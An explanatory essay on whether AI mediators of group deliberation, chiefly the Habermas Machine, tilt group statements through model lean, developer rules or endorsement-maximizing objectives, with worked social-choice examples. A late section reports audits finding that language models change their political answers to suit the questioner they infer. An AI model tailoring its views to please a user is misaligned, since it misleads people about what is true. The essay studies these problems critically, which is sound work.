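# Do language-model mediators steer the groups they serve? Political lean, training objectives and the evidence

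## What language-model mediators do and where a lean can enter

A language-model mediator is an AI system that takes several people's opinions and writes a text meant to represent the group. Researchers have tried such systems on small groups of strangers and in a virtual citizens' assembly (residents chosen by lot to discuss a public question). Their developers also see uses in contract talks, party platforms and school boards.

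Writing for a group gives the writer some power over what the group appears to think. A human chair can slant the minutes, but members often know the chair's politics and can watch for it. A language model can also have a *lean*, a consistent tilt toward one side of an issue, whatever the cause. The question is whether mediators move groups toward positions that reflect this lean, the developer's training choices or the goal the developer set for the system. This could happen without participants noticing or anyone intending it.

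### Three jobs

*Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) cites a list of eleven possible uses of AI in citizens' assemblies, from translation to writing consensus statements. Three jobs let a model influence what a group appears to think or how the group reaches that view.

The first is drafting, in which the model reads what group members wrote and produces a *group statement* for them to rate or rank. Their *endorsement* is how strongly they say they agree with it.

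The second job is summarizing. A consultation may bring in thousands of comments, which a model condenses for the organizers. The people who wrote the comments often don't read the summary, so they may never get to object to it. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) noted in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* that earlier research on summarizing opinions also left out the original writers and had outside judges assess the summaries.

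The third job is facilitating. A *facilitator* is a model that takes part in a live group discussion by summarizing, questioning or prompting. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate task from drafting, since it includes work such as sharing out speaking time and keeping the conversation moving. A facilitator that produces no final text may still have an effect through whom it prompts and about what.

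### How a model acquires its habits

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model until it predicts the next word well across a very large collection of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any text, and its tendencies come from the text it learned from.

Post-training is all the further training that developers do on the base model, using smaller, selected material such as model answers and human ratings. It gives a chatbot its manners, refusals and apparent values. Fine-tuning is the general term for such further training, including training for a single narrow task.

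A reward model is a language model that outputs a number predicting how much people will like a text. Developers train it on human choices between texts, and can then use its scores to train another model or to choose among several drafts. Its scores therefore reflect the preferences of the people who made those choices, as well as the effects of its own pretraining.

### The Habermas Machine, step by step

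The best-documented drafting system is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, 2024). It is named after Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under idealized conditions. The system contains two models, one that writes and one that scores. Both started as versions of Chinchilla, a pretrained DeepMind model rather than a chatbot, and were then fine-tuned for this one task. Tessler, Evans and colleagues point out that one could also build such a system from prompted chatbots like Gemini, ChatGPT or Claude, in which case it would inherit each chatbot's general post-training.

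The process begins with a question. For the experiments, the developers wrote 175 seed questions about British public life, had Chinchilla generate 10,000 more, and vetted the output down to about 5,500. Palomo Hernández objects that this puts the AI system in charge of the political agenda, which seems too strong, given that people wrote the seeds and screened the results. But the developers removed questions that they thought might provoke offensive commentary, and so decided which disagreements the participants would have. An organization using the system would presumably bring its own question, so at this stage a lean could enter only through the wording.

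Next, participants in groups of up to five each get five minutes to write their opinion privately, in a paragraph of 10 to 200 words. They do not talk to one another. Professional mediators call this a caucus, in which each party deals with the mediator alone and the mediator then makes a proposal to all. This spares people the pressure of a group discussion, but it also means that what they learn about one another comes through the mediator's text.

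The larger model, with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), now receives the question and all the opinions and writes 16 candidate group statements. A lean can enter most directly at this step. The five short opinions don't determine which argument goes first, which reservation gets only a subordinate clause, or whether the statement offers a compromise that nobody had proposed. These choices depend on tendencies the model acquired partly in pretraining and partly in fine-tuning on statements that earlier participants had rated as high in quality.

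Selecting statements for quality could introduce a political lean. In the 2022 predecessor of the system, Bakker and colleagues kept statements with an average quality rating of at least 6 out of 7. They ignored the agreement ratings for a good reason, which was to keep the model producing a range of stances, but they conceded that people may use quality as a stand-in for agreement. If raters think their own side's reasoning is better put, selecting for quality also partly selects for their politics.

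The predecessor also illustrates a simpler problem, which is that opinions can be left out. To get training examples for groups of different sizes, its developers sometimes withheld one or two participants' opinions from the model without telling anyone. A fluent paragraph doesn't show that an opinion is missing, so a mediator that tends to omit a certain kind of opinion would produce text that looks just as complete.

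Tessler, Evans and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the system forces the 16 candidate statements to cover the range of views in the group, since the software only prevented exact duplicates. They compare this to an election with an honest count and a poor slate of candidates. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) formalize this concern by treating the writing model as a probability distribution over possible statements. A minority's power to block a statement then depends on how much of that distribution it likes better, so voters must be able to broadly accept the distribution. They suggest drawing candidate statements from a base model, because base models seem politically more moderate than post-trained ones, or from a model fine-tuned for neutrality. In their own experiments, they instead pick a random voter's characteristics and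 have the model write from that voter's perspective.

Sixteen drafts are too many for people to read and rank several times an hour, so a second, smaller model with 1.4 billion parameters, the *personalized reward model*, predicts how each participant would rank them. It takes in the question, one participant's opinion and one draft, and returns a score for how much that participant would agree with the draft. Five participants and 16 drafts make 80 scores, and each participant's scores give their predicted ranking.

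The developers trained this model on rankings from earlier participants, which they broke down into pairs. Write $r(q, o_i, s)$ for the score of statement $s$, given question $q$ and the opinion $o_i$ of person $i$. Training adjusts the scores so that the formula below, known as the Bradley–Terry model, matches the choices people actually made:

$$P(i \text{ prefers } s \text{ to } t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(r(q,o_i,s) - r(q,o_i,t)\right)}}$$

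Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means a chance of about 73%.

A participant's opinion averages 65 words, so it covers little of what a candidate statement might contain. Suppose a participant opposes a higher fuel tax because of the cost to commuters, and a candidate statement adds a sentence about subsidizing buses, which the participant never mentioned. The score must then depend on what people with similar opinions liked in the training data and on associations left over from pretraining. If those associations lean in one direction, the errors in the score will lean the same way.

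The model can also predict some people's preferences less accurately than others'. Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that it may misread people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views. The training participants were British crowd workers, few of whom were over 65. A participant whose preferences the model predicts badly still has one full vote in the simulated election, but that vote may reflect someone else's preferences.

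In the election that follows, an *aggregation rule* turns the predicted rankings into one winner. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares drafts two at a time by counting how many rankings place one above the other. A draft that beats every other draft wins, and a further procedure settles the cases where none does. Near-identical drafts do not split the vote, which matters when one model has written all of them.

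The rule has no political content, but it determines whose dissatisfaction counts. If three members are on one side of an issue and two on the other, a majority rule can choose a text that pleases the three, while a rule that prioritizes the least satisfied member might choose a different text from the same 16. The designers can change the rule without retraining either model. But the rule can select only from what the writing model produced, so a good rule may weed out lopsided drafts only if balanced ones are available.

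The system repeats the drafting, scoring and voting several times to produce a short list. As Chooi and colleagues describe the procedure, participants receive four drafts, each the winner from a separate set of 16. They rate how strongly they endorse each draft and how well it is argued, then rank all four. The Schulze method again picks the winner, this time from the participants' actual rankings.

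Participants then write private critiques of the winning statement. The writing model drafts new candidates from the critiques, the original opinions and the winning statement. The reward model scores these candidates using each person's opinion and critique, and the group ranks the new short list. Finally, everyone chooses between the first winner and the revised one.

Critiques are the one point where participants can push back in their own words, and they may correct a tilt in the first statement. The tilt may also survive, because people comment on the draft they are shown. The first statement therefore sets the topics of the second round, and an argument left out of it comes back only if someone notices the omission. No formula fixes how much weight a critique gets in the rewrite. The writing model may reduce a flat objection to a passing acknowledgment or reshape the whole text around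 it.

### Why participants may not notice

Participants read only four of the 64 drafts, each the winner from a set of 16. They rank these four, and if all four tilt the same way, the ranking still produces a tilted winner. They can also rate every statement low, but they are unlikely to do so over a moderate tilt in an agreeable, well-written text, because they have no untilted version to compare it with. Nor have they read the other members' opinions, so they cannot check whether the text represents those opinions fairly.

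Participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements, which might have made them either more or less wary. In a letter to *Science*, the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg worried that participants judged the system partly by its apparent objectivity. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, they argued that trust in the system may stem from a misunderstanding of design choices such as the ranking method and the tuning of the models.

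Tessler, Evans and colleagues propose showing participants the reward model's predictions and letting them correct the wrong ones. This would help with a lean in the predictions but not with one in the drafts, because participants would still be reacting to drafts the model wrote.

### Three sources of a tilt

When a group statement tilts, the cause may be the model's own lean, which came from its pretraining text and its raters. It may also be the developer's rules about tone, topics to avoid and what a respectful statement looks like. The developer chose these rules deliberately, though perhaps without thinking of them as political. A third possible cause is the training objective, which for the Habermas Machine was to maximize endorsement.

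An objective can shift a text even if the model has no political lean. Tessler, Evans and colleagues themselves warn that optimizing for endorsement in very large groups might produce short, bland statements with little substance, which would not serve people who wanted something specific. Some critics dispute the goal itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that designing for consensus may conflict with Habermas's idea of deliberation, and Palomo Hernández holds that the design overstates how desirable agreement is.

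The distinction matters because each source needs a different remedy. Replacing Chinchilla with another model would change the lean but not any pull toward blandness. Changing the aggregation rule might do the reverse. The three sources can look identical in a finished statement. If a demand for lower immigration is missing, for example, the cause could be the model's habits, a developer's rule about sensitive topics, or that including the demand lost too many votes.

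### Drift, steering and convergence

Suppose five neighbors discuss closing their high street to cars. On a scale from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly in favor), their ratings start at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, an average of 4. After a session with a mediator, their ratings are 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6, an average of 4.8.

The neighbors ended closer together than they began, which is *convergence*. The gap between the extremes shrank from 4 points to 2. Their average also moved 0.8 points toward closing the street, and a measured shift in one direction is *drift*. Either can occur alone. If the neighbors had finished at 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5, they would have converged with no drift, while a one-point rise for everyone would have been drift without convergence. Drift can also occur in texts. If the five opinions balance out and the group statement backs the closure, there is drift between input and output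 even if no neighbor changes their mind.

The drift alone does not show that the mediator did anything wrong, because the neighbor at 6 may have had a good argument about child safety that the mediator passed on faithfully. *Steering* is the part of a drift that comes from the mediator rather than from what the participants said to each other. If the same five people would have ended at 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5 (an average of 4.2) after hearing the same arguments in an even-handed form, then 0.2 points of the drift came from the neighbors' own arguments and 0.6 points were steering.

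A lean would show up across many such groups as a pattern of drafts that favor closing streets whatever the neighbors think. It may not steer the group, since members may vote those drafts down or not be swayed by them. Steering can also occur without a lean, through the developer's norms or the objective. The figure of 4.2 is hard to determine because no group goes through the same discussion twice. Researchers have to estimate it from comparable groups that had a different mediator or none.

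## What maximizing endorsement favors

Tessler and colleagues state the Habermas Machine's objective as "maximizing group approval ratings". This leaves open how to combine the ratings of people who disagree, and which text to return when several would please the group about equally. The objective may therefore not be neutral, even though the ratings come from the participants.

### Four ways to combine ratings

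Let the utility $u_i$ measure how strongly person $i$ endorses a statement. A *utilitarian* rule picks the statement with the highest average utility. A *Rawlsian* rule, named after the philosopher John Rawls, scores each statement by the utility of the person who likes it least and picks the statement with the highest score. *Nash welfare* multiplies the utilities together, so a statement that leaves one person near zero scores badly even if everyone else strongly endorses it.

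Bakker and colleagues treated these three rules as settings of one formula from welfare economics:

$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha} + u_2^{1-\alpha} + \cdots + u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how much extra weight goes to people with low utility. At $\alpha = 0$ the formula is the plain average of the utilities. As $\alpha$ approaches 1 it becomes the $n$th root of their product, which ranks statements in the same order as Nash welfare. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, only the lowest utility counts.

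All three rules assume that one person's strength of feeling can be compared with another's. Tessler and colleagues call that assumption questionable and warn that participants might gain an advantage by overstating how much they like or dislike an option. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which needs only each person's ranking of the statements.

The example of the five neighbors who disagree about closing their high street to cars, with their starting views changed, shows how far the rules can diverge. A *position score* rates each opinion and each possible statement from 0 (fully against) to 1 (fully in favor). The neighbors' scores are now 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9.

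Suppose a person's utility is 1 minus the distance between their position and the statement's. The utilitarian winner is the median, 0.4, where the five distances add to 1.1. Moving the statement to 0.5 brings it closer to two neighbors but farther from three, which raises the total to 1.2. If utility instead falls with the square of the distance, large gaps count for more and the utilitarian winner is the mean, 0.46. The Rawlsian winner is 0.5 either way, since any other point is farther from the neighbor at 0.1 or the one at 0.9.

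If 0.4 is among the drafts, it wins under the Schulze method. The neighbors at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 prefer it to any higher statement, and those at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 prefer it to any lower one, so a majority favors it over every alternative.

| Rule | Winner with plain distance | Winner with squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Nash welfare | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Rawlsian | 0.50 | 0.50 |
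| Schulze | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The choice of rule moves the winner by up to 0.1, here toward closing the street, because the most enthusiastic neighbor is farther from the median than the most hostile one. If the positions were mirrored, the same change of rule would move the winner the other way. A rule would therefore produce a consistent political tilt only if the outliers tended to be on the same side of many issues.

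Exaggerating an opinion also shifts the result by a different amount under each rule. If the neighbor at 0.9 writes an opinion that reads as 1.0, the Rawlsian winner rises to 0.55 and the mean to 0.48, while the median stays at 0.4.

### When many statements win equally

So far the example has assumed that every small difference in position changes how much people like a statement. Suppose instead that each neighbor endorses any statement within 0.5 of their own view and rejects everything else. The neighbor at 0.1 accepts statements up to 0.6, the neighbor at 0.9 accepts statements from 0.4 upward, and the other three accept everything from 0.4 to 0.6. All five neighbors therefore endorse every statement in that range, and all four rules give those statements equal scores.

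More generally, if people accept anything within a distance $t$ of their own view, the unanimous range runs from $0.9 - t$ to $0.1 + t$. It is empty when $t$ is below 0.4, contains only 0.5 when $t$ is 0.4, and is 0.4 wide when $t$ is 0.6. A group's ratings therefore determine the result less when its members are more tolerant.

Within that range, the statement depends on where the writing model tends to draft. If one model tends to draft at 0.4 and another at 0.6, they will return statements at those positions, and all five neighbors will support either one. Over hundreds of similar groups, the two models' statements would differ by 0.2 on average. That difference would be steering, even though the endorsement ratings would be identical.

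Real ratings are coarse, though not all-or-nothing. Under the plain-distance assumption, moving the statement from 0.4 to 0.5 increases the neighbors' average distance from it by 0.02. That is about an eighth of a point on a seven-point scale, if the scale's six steps cover the whole range from 0 to 1. People probably can't rate statements that finely. Bakker and colleagues had participants rate every statement twice, and 31% of participants in the evaluations fell below the threshold for consistency.

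Their reward model was not trained on such close calls either, because they dropped every pair of statements that a participant had rated within one point of each other. The model may still rank close statements sensibly, but small differences in its scores are weak grounds for preferring one political position to another.

### Does vague wording win?

"We should close the high street on Saturdays" is fairly definite, while "We should make the high street better for people on foot" could mean anything from wider pavements to a full closure. We can model a vague statement as covering every position within a distance $v$ of its center. If each reader interprets it as the covered position closest to their own view, they accept it whenever its center is within $t + v$ of that view.

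With $t = 0.5$ and $v = 0.2$, the range of centers that win unanimously grows from 0.4–0.6 to 0.2–0.8. In a less tolerant group, with $t = 0.3$, no precise statement satisfies all five neighbors, but a vague one centered on 0.5 does. This vague statement would also do well in a ranked vote. It covers 0.3 to 0.7, so it is closer to four of the neighbors than a precise statement at 0.4 is, and equally close to the fifth.

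All of this depends on charitable reading. A wary reader might judge a vague statement by the worst thing it would permit and accept it only if its center lay within $t - v$, so vagueness would narrow the range. The arithmetic doesn't show which kind of reader is more common.

If readers favor vagueness even slightly, choosing the best of 16 drafts will amplify the effect. When scores follow a bell curve and the drafts are independent, the highest of 16 scores is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If vagueness has a correlation of 0.3 with predicted endorsement, the winning drafts will on average be about half a standard deviation vaguer than the typical draft. The same calculation applies to any other trait that correlates slightly with the reward model's score, including a political lean.

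Bakker and colleagues asked participants to rate agreement and quality, not vagueness, but some of their results are relevant to vagueness. Before seeing any machine-written text, participants rated a blunt position statement such as "We should lower the speed limit on roads," which split the group in about half of the rounds. In those rounds, 65.6% of the best model's statements divided the group less than the position statement had, and 40.8% of the rounds produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with. The comparison favors the mediator, since many softer sentences on the same topic would also divide people less.

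Stronger evidence comes from statements that the model wrote without seeing everyone's opinion. Participants whose opinions were excluded agreed with these statements less than the others did, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale, although the two groups' quality ratings did not reliably differ. Statements vague enough to suit anybody should have suited both groups equally, so the gap counts against vagueness as the whole explanation. The gap is modest, though, and the statements may still have owed much of their support to general appeal.

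A comparison with human writing leaves more room for doubt. Participants rated three machine-written statements alongside the opinions of the three other people in their group. They rated their favorite machine statement above their favorite human opinion 65% of the time, or 59.5% on topics outside the training data. The statements' position alone would not obviously produce this preference. In the example, a statement at 0.4 is clearly better only for the neighbor who holds that position. The neighbors at 0.3 and 0.6 each have someone else's opinion equally close to their own, and those at 0.1 and 0.9 have a closer one.

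The three machine statements may have taken different positions, which would give each participant more to choose from. If they did not, the extra support must have come from something else, such as breadth, polish or vagueness. Bakker and colleagues say they do not know exactly why people preferred the statements.

The training procedure also discouraged vagueness. The developers told participants that a high-quality statement should be clear and "justify its stated position on the question". They then trained the writing model on statements with high quality ratings, so it learned mostly from texts that participants had judged by that standard.

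Tessler and colleagues report that the Habermas Machine's statements were informative in groups of up to five, but they worry that statements for very large groups would be bland. The model above suggests one possible reason. A large group is more likely to include people at both ends of the scale, and a statement can satisfy people at both 0 and 1 only if $t + v$ is at least 0.5. If people are no more tolerant than before, only vaguer wording can raise the sum to that level. This pressure is strongest when the aim is to satisfy everyone, since a statement can win a majority without satisfying the people at the ends.

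### Moderation and the status quo

All four rules favor the middle of the group, which may be far from the middle of the political spectrum. If the neighbors stood at 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0, the utilitarian winner under plain distance would be 0.9. So the objective doesn't make a one-sided group moderate, but it does mean that outliers see a milder view than their own published in the group's name. However, Tessler and colleagues found that the machine's revised statements tended to give minority opinions more than their proportional weight.

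A preference for the status quo needs a further assumption, because none of the formulas treats the existing arrangement differently from other options. One plausible assumption is that people tolerate familiar things more readily than new ones. Suppose the present street layout sits at 0.2 on the scale. Each neighbor will accept a change only if it lies within 0.3 of their own view, but will tolerate the present layout from as far as 0.7 away. The present layout is then the only option that all five accept, even though four of them would like more restrictions on cars.

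Bakker and colleagues printed one example that fits this pattern. They had picked it at random from questions on which people disagreed. Three participants considered whether to lower speed limits. One wanted lower limits because of pollution, fuel use and road deaths. Another thought the higher limits were fine but wanted the lower ones, such as those in built-up areas, reduced and better enforced. The third was mostly content.

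The group statement described the current limits as appropriate and called for stricter enforcement near schools and more education about the effects of speeding. It replaced the demand for lower limits with the call for education and dropped the idea of reducing limits in built-up areas. But two of the three participants were broadly satisfied with the existing limits, so a rule that favored the median might have produced much the same text. To detect a pull toward the status quo, researchers would need to study many groups whose median member wanted change and check whether the statements called for less change than that member did.

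### Does the choice of rule matter in practice?

Bakker and colleagues tested whether the aggregation rule made a difference. They had the same system select statements under the utilitarian, Nash and Rawlsian rules, then used people's actual ratings to score each selection by all three standards. Each rule should have scored best by its own standard, but none did. In the only difference distinguishable from chance, statements chosen by the utilitarian rule did better for the least satisfied member than statements chosen by the Rawlsian rule, which is meant to favor that member.

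Their explanation is that the utilitarian selection had already raised the agreement of the least satisfied members, which left the other rules little to improve. In the example of the neighbors, the rules disagree only between 0.4 and 0.5, which suggests another possible explanation. If the 16 drafts are close together, every rule will pick nearly the same one. The null result suggests that changing the rule will do little when the drafts are similar, but it doesn't prove that the rules are interchangeable.

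Evidence on how much selection contributes has shifted over time. In the 2022 study, choosing the best of 16 drafts added less to agreement than fine-tuning the writing model did. In the researchers' regression, selection added 0.12 and fine-tuning 0.40 on familiar topics, while on new topics selection added 0.26 and fine-tuning 0.35. For the later Habermas Machine, Tessler and colleagues report that the simulated election (the reward model together with the aggregation rule) was "most responsible" for the highly endorsed statements. They cite ablation tests, which remove parts of a system to see what each contributes.

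The later reward model learned from people's rankings of statements rather than from separate ratings, which may explain some of the change. Tessler and colleagues note that this relatively small model outperformed a large, state-of-the-art language model without the same training. A mediator built from off-the-shelf chatbots might therefore select statements less accurately.

The writing model can determine what a statement says even if it contributes little to how much people like it, so the ablation result doesn't show that the model hardly matters. Where several positions would win about the same support, the election can produce a highly endorsed statement while the drafts determine which position it takes.

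### Applying fairness word by word

Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, describe this as a form of agenda control. They object that existing methods either ask a model to write something fair or hold a vote on texts it has already written. Both leave the model to decide which parts of people's opinions to emphasize and which trade-offs to make, and nobody can inspect those decisions.

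Their alternative applies social choice to every token, which is a word or part of a word. They treat writing as a Markov decision process, a series of choices in which each option depends only on the current state. The state is the text so far, and each choice adds a token. An ordinary language model proposes likely next tokens. Each participant also has a stand-in, a language model prompted with that participant's opinion, and the probability that the stand-in assigns to a token measures how well the token suits that person. For a complete statement $X$, participant $i$'s utility is

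$$U_i(X) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log \pi_i(s_{t-1}, a_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the token at step $t$, $s_{t-1}$ is the text before it, $\pi_i$ is the stand-in's probability, $\ell$ is the number of tokens and $\beta$ is a scaling constant.

Blair and Larson prove a fairness guarantee, but it applies to a lottery over statements and not to any single statement. The lottery lies in the *ex-ante core*, which means that no subgroup could do better by taking its proportional share of the probability and spending it as it liked. In their notation, a subgroup $S$ of the group $N$ can block a lottery $p$ if it can find another lottery $p'$ such that

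$$\frac{|S|}{|N|}\, U_i(p') \ge U_i(p) \quad \text{for every } i \in S$$

with a strict improvement for at least one member. Utility in this part of the work is the expected probability of the text under each stand-in, without the logarithm.

If three people value only statement A and two value only statement B, a utilitarian rule always returns A and the pair gets nothing. The pair can block that result, because their 40% share would let them have B two times in five. Maximizing Nash welfare gives A a 60% chance and B a 40% chance, and neither side can improve on that with its own share. Blair and Larson use the same principle to build a lottery over whole texts.

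The guarantee holds before the draw, but if the lottery picks A, the group is left with a single text that two members reject. The guarantee also covers only the statements under consideration, and there are too many possible texts to consider them all. Blair and Larson suggest searching over blocks of tokens instead, but they prove that in the worst case this can lose an arbitrarily large share of the achievable Nash welfare. The statements considered still depend on which tokens the language model proposes, so the method reduces the model's control of the agenda but doesn't remove it.

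For a single statement, Blair and Larson drop the guarantee and search for the text with the best Rawlsian score. *Beam search* keeps several promising unfinished texts at each step, while *finite lookahead* explores a few tokens ahead before committing to the next one. They explain that taking the best token at each step would be worse, because when no next word suits everyone, this method may choose uninformative words that avoid commitment. Looking ahead lets the search begin with a contentious claim and then qualify it. In this way, an objective could produce vague text even if no participant wanted it.

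They first tested the methods on three questions from the Habermas Machine experiments. They scored each statement by perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability, and used the highest value among the stand-ins, so lower scores are better. Beam search averaged 2.87, finite lookahead 4.18 and the best of four ordinary drafts 6.35. A version of the Habermas Machine built from a prompted model scored 9.67, and the original machine's statements scored 15.69.

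These figures favor the new methods because the searches optimized nearly the same quantity that the test measured, using the same model. Blair and Larson caution that the original machine's poor score may reflect its different language model. A further test on five questions weakened the case for working token by token. It used a different writing model and scored the texts with that model, a second model, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which ranked the statements on each participant's behalf. The last column gives the method's worst rank in any participant's ranking. Lower numbers are better in every column.

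| Method | Perplexity, writing model | Perplexity, second model | Worst rank, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 drafts | 7.43 | 7.58 | 3.33 |
| Best of 5 drafts | 9.75 | 7.67 | 5.33 |
| Beam search | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Finite lookahead | 8.01 | 8.49 | 5.80 |
| Prompted Habermas Machine | 17.11 | 12.48 | 5.40 |

Choosing from 50 complete drafts did best on every measure. No participants rated these statements, so all of the results depend on the stand-ins or on GPT-4.1. Blair and Larson compared stand-ins with real ratings from 42 people who each judged five statements about abortion. The correlation was positive and rose when the stand-in received more of the person's written opinion, but they describe it as "still somewhat low".

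The sample texts give further reason for caution. One question was whether we live in a golden age of democracy. The best-scoring method, beam search, produced a statement that opened with a flat denial, although one participant had answered with a plain yes and two more had judged the present favorably by comparison. Finite lookahead produced a long paragraph that described the state of democracy as "complex and multifaceted".

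The original Habermas Machine's statements in the same set are not especially vague. On two of the three questions, its statement copies one participant's opinion almost word for word. A thoughtful, moderate member's paragraph may well please the whole group, but the statement's content then depends heavily on whose paragraph the writing model happened to copy.

### Is agreement the right target?

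Several critics object to aiming for agreement at all, however it is measured. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces, how morally inclusive it is, and what idea of rationality it implies. One of his central points, as summarized in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, is that Habermas treats consensus as a precondition of the right kind of discussion, not the goal around which to organize it.

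Palomo Hernández develops a similar reading. People who discuss something in good faith must be open to agreeing, or they are just trying to impose their will. That doesn't mean their discussion ought to end in agreement, and in 2022 Habermas himself called consensus "unattainable". Palomo Hernández argues that the machine, by contrast, cannot conclude that the parties' positions are irreconcilable.

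This is partly right. The procedure picks the highest-scoring draft, so it always returns a winner, even for neighbors so intolerant that no statement satisfies them all. The ratings can still show this failure. In the 2022 study, the best model produced no unanimously supported statement in about 59% of the rounds that began with a split. The statement's text is more likely to hide the failure, since "We believe" reads the same whether three people endorsed it or five.

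Palomo Hernández also objects that the machine's standard of fairness is utilitarian, though that description fits the 2022 system better than its successor, which counts rankings. His deeper objection applies to both, because each takes people's preferences as given and selects the text that best fits them. He thinks deliberation should help people work out what their preferences ought to be by giving one another reasons.

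In Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra asks whether the machine helps people understand their opponents or only finds a "linguistic compromise" that leaves the conflict in place. The vague statement that united the intolerant neighbors would be such a compromise, because none of them had changed their mind. In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) argue more broadly against treating democratic problems as technical ones. Some participants may share the doubts about agreement, since people in live discussions have sometimes preferred facilitators that did not increase it.

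Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground need not mean a shared position. A statement that the group "agrees on X, but disagrees on Y" could provide an agenda for the next discussion or a vote. People might also accept an outcome they dislike because they consider the process fair. The researchers add that the system's texts are proposals for people to criticize, amend or reject, and that the system should not produce binding policies on its own.

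Maximizing endorsement allows for statements that report disagreement. All five neighbors could endorse a sentence saying that they want less traffic but are split over closing the street, because it would be true. But a mediator might not write such a sentence. Tessler and colleagues describe the 2024 statements as taking the form "We believe ABC" and say the approach could also record disagreement. The 2022 instructions may even have discouraged this, since raters who expect a good statement to justify its position could mark down one that reports two positions and defends neither. A developer who wanted statements of disagreement would probably have to ask for them and reward them.

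*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes a way to do so. Each draft would have to include a "tension" line naming the value conflicts that remain unresolved, and the system would choose among drafts with a broader score:

$$\text{score}(s) = w_1\,\text{Endorse}(s) + w_2\,\text{Coverage}(s) + w_3\,\text{Diversity}(s) - w_4\,\text{Erasure}(s)$$

Coverage measures how closely the statement's clauses match each cluster of opinions. Diversity measures the same match for minority clusters, and erasure penalizes leaving out important critiques. Facilitators and participants' representatives would agree on limits for the four weights before the discussion began.

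No experiment has yet tested the proposal. Its measures rely on similarity between pieces of text, so a clause that mentions a minority's argument only to dismiss it might still count as covering it. The weights would also influence the outcome, much as an aggregation rule does. An organizer who raised the weight on diversity could get a different winner from the same drafts, even if nobody's opinion had changed.

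## Political lean in models and in reward models

When several group statements would win about equal support, a political lean in the models can determine which one the group gets. Researchers have mostly looked for such a lean through audits, which test a model without a group.

### Questionnaires

The oldest kind of audit gives a model a political questionnaire designed for people and scores its answers as it would a person's. *POW* (2025), which reviews this work, cites a study in which 14 of 15 such tests placed ChatGPT on the left. It adds that most models score as economically left-leaning and fairly liberal by default.

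Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, repeated the exercise with six models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. They used the 62-item Political Compass Test, 25 questions from a Pew Research typology of American voters, and 1,540 questions from Pew's opinion surveys. For the opinion-survey questions, they compared each model's answers with those of real Democrats and Republicans using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much one set of answers would have to shift along the answer scale to match the other.

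All six models leaned left on all three instruments. Their scores on the Political Compass Test ranged from −1.23 to −0.42, on a scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right). They were closer to Democrats on 57–63% of the survey questions, a modest lean, and on 75–82% of the 293 questions that divided the parties most.

The researchers then added one sentence before each question: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." On the 500 survey questions with the widest party gaps, this reduced how often the models were closer to Democrats from 70–77% to 14–43%. GPT-5's score on the Political Compass Test went from about −1.07 to +0.47, and only GPT-4o stayed left of the midpoint. A matching sentence from a "progressive Democrat" had much less effect, raising the share closer to Democrats to 85–93%. The average shift to the right, measured in Wasserstein distance, was eight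 times the shift to the left.

Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the models were already adapting to a questioner they took to be left-leaning. When asked which answer the questioner wanted to hear, the models chose the Democrat-favored option 75% of the time with no introduction and 87% of the time after the progressive introduction. In a separate test, the models described the likely questioner as a researcher, pollster or academic 94% of the time, often citing the multiple-choice format.

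This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. As Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge, a model's account of its answers may not match what produces them. A left-leaning model might also predict that people expect the same answer it would give itself. The researchers point out that the models with the strongest left lean moved furthest right (a correlation of 0.80). But there were only six models, and if they all ended up in roughly the same place, those that started further left had to move further, whatever the cause. The added sentence is also ambiguous, since a model could treat it as a request to answer as a conservative Republican would.

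If one sentence moves most of the models across the midpoint, a questionnaire can't be measuring a fixed position. The direction of the default lean seems more reliable than any particular score. In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, Hagendorff (2025) considers the lean real but says that many multiple-choice studies use poor methods and produce unreliable results. He cites work in which models' positions changed with the topic or phrasing, and a study in which the left lean persisted after controls for phrasing.

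### What readers notice

Some researchers ask people to rate the slant of a model's written answers instead of giving the model multiple-choice questions. Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, describes a study by the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left lean in how models discussed contentious topics. This agreement is evidence that people weren't simply seeing bias against their own side, because Democrats would then have perceived a lean to the right. Prompting could make many of the models more neutral, and more users trusted the neutral version.

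Readers' ratings suggest that people can notice a slant when a researcher asks them to look for one, but participants in a mediated discussion usually aren't asked to. The ratings can't show whether an answer is wrong, since a well-supported claim may still sound partisan.

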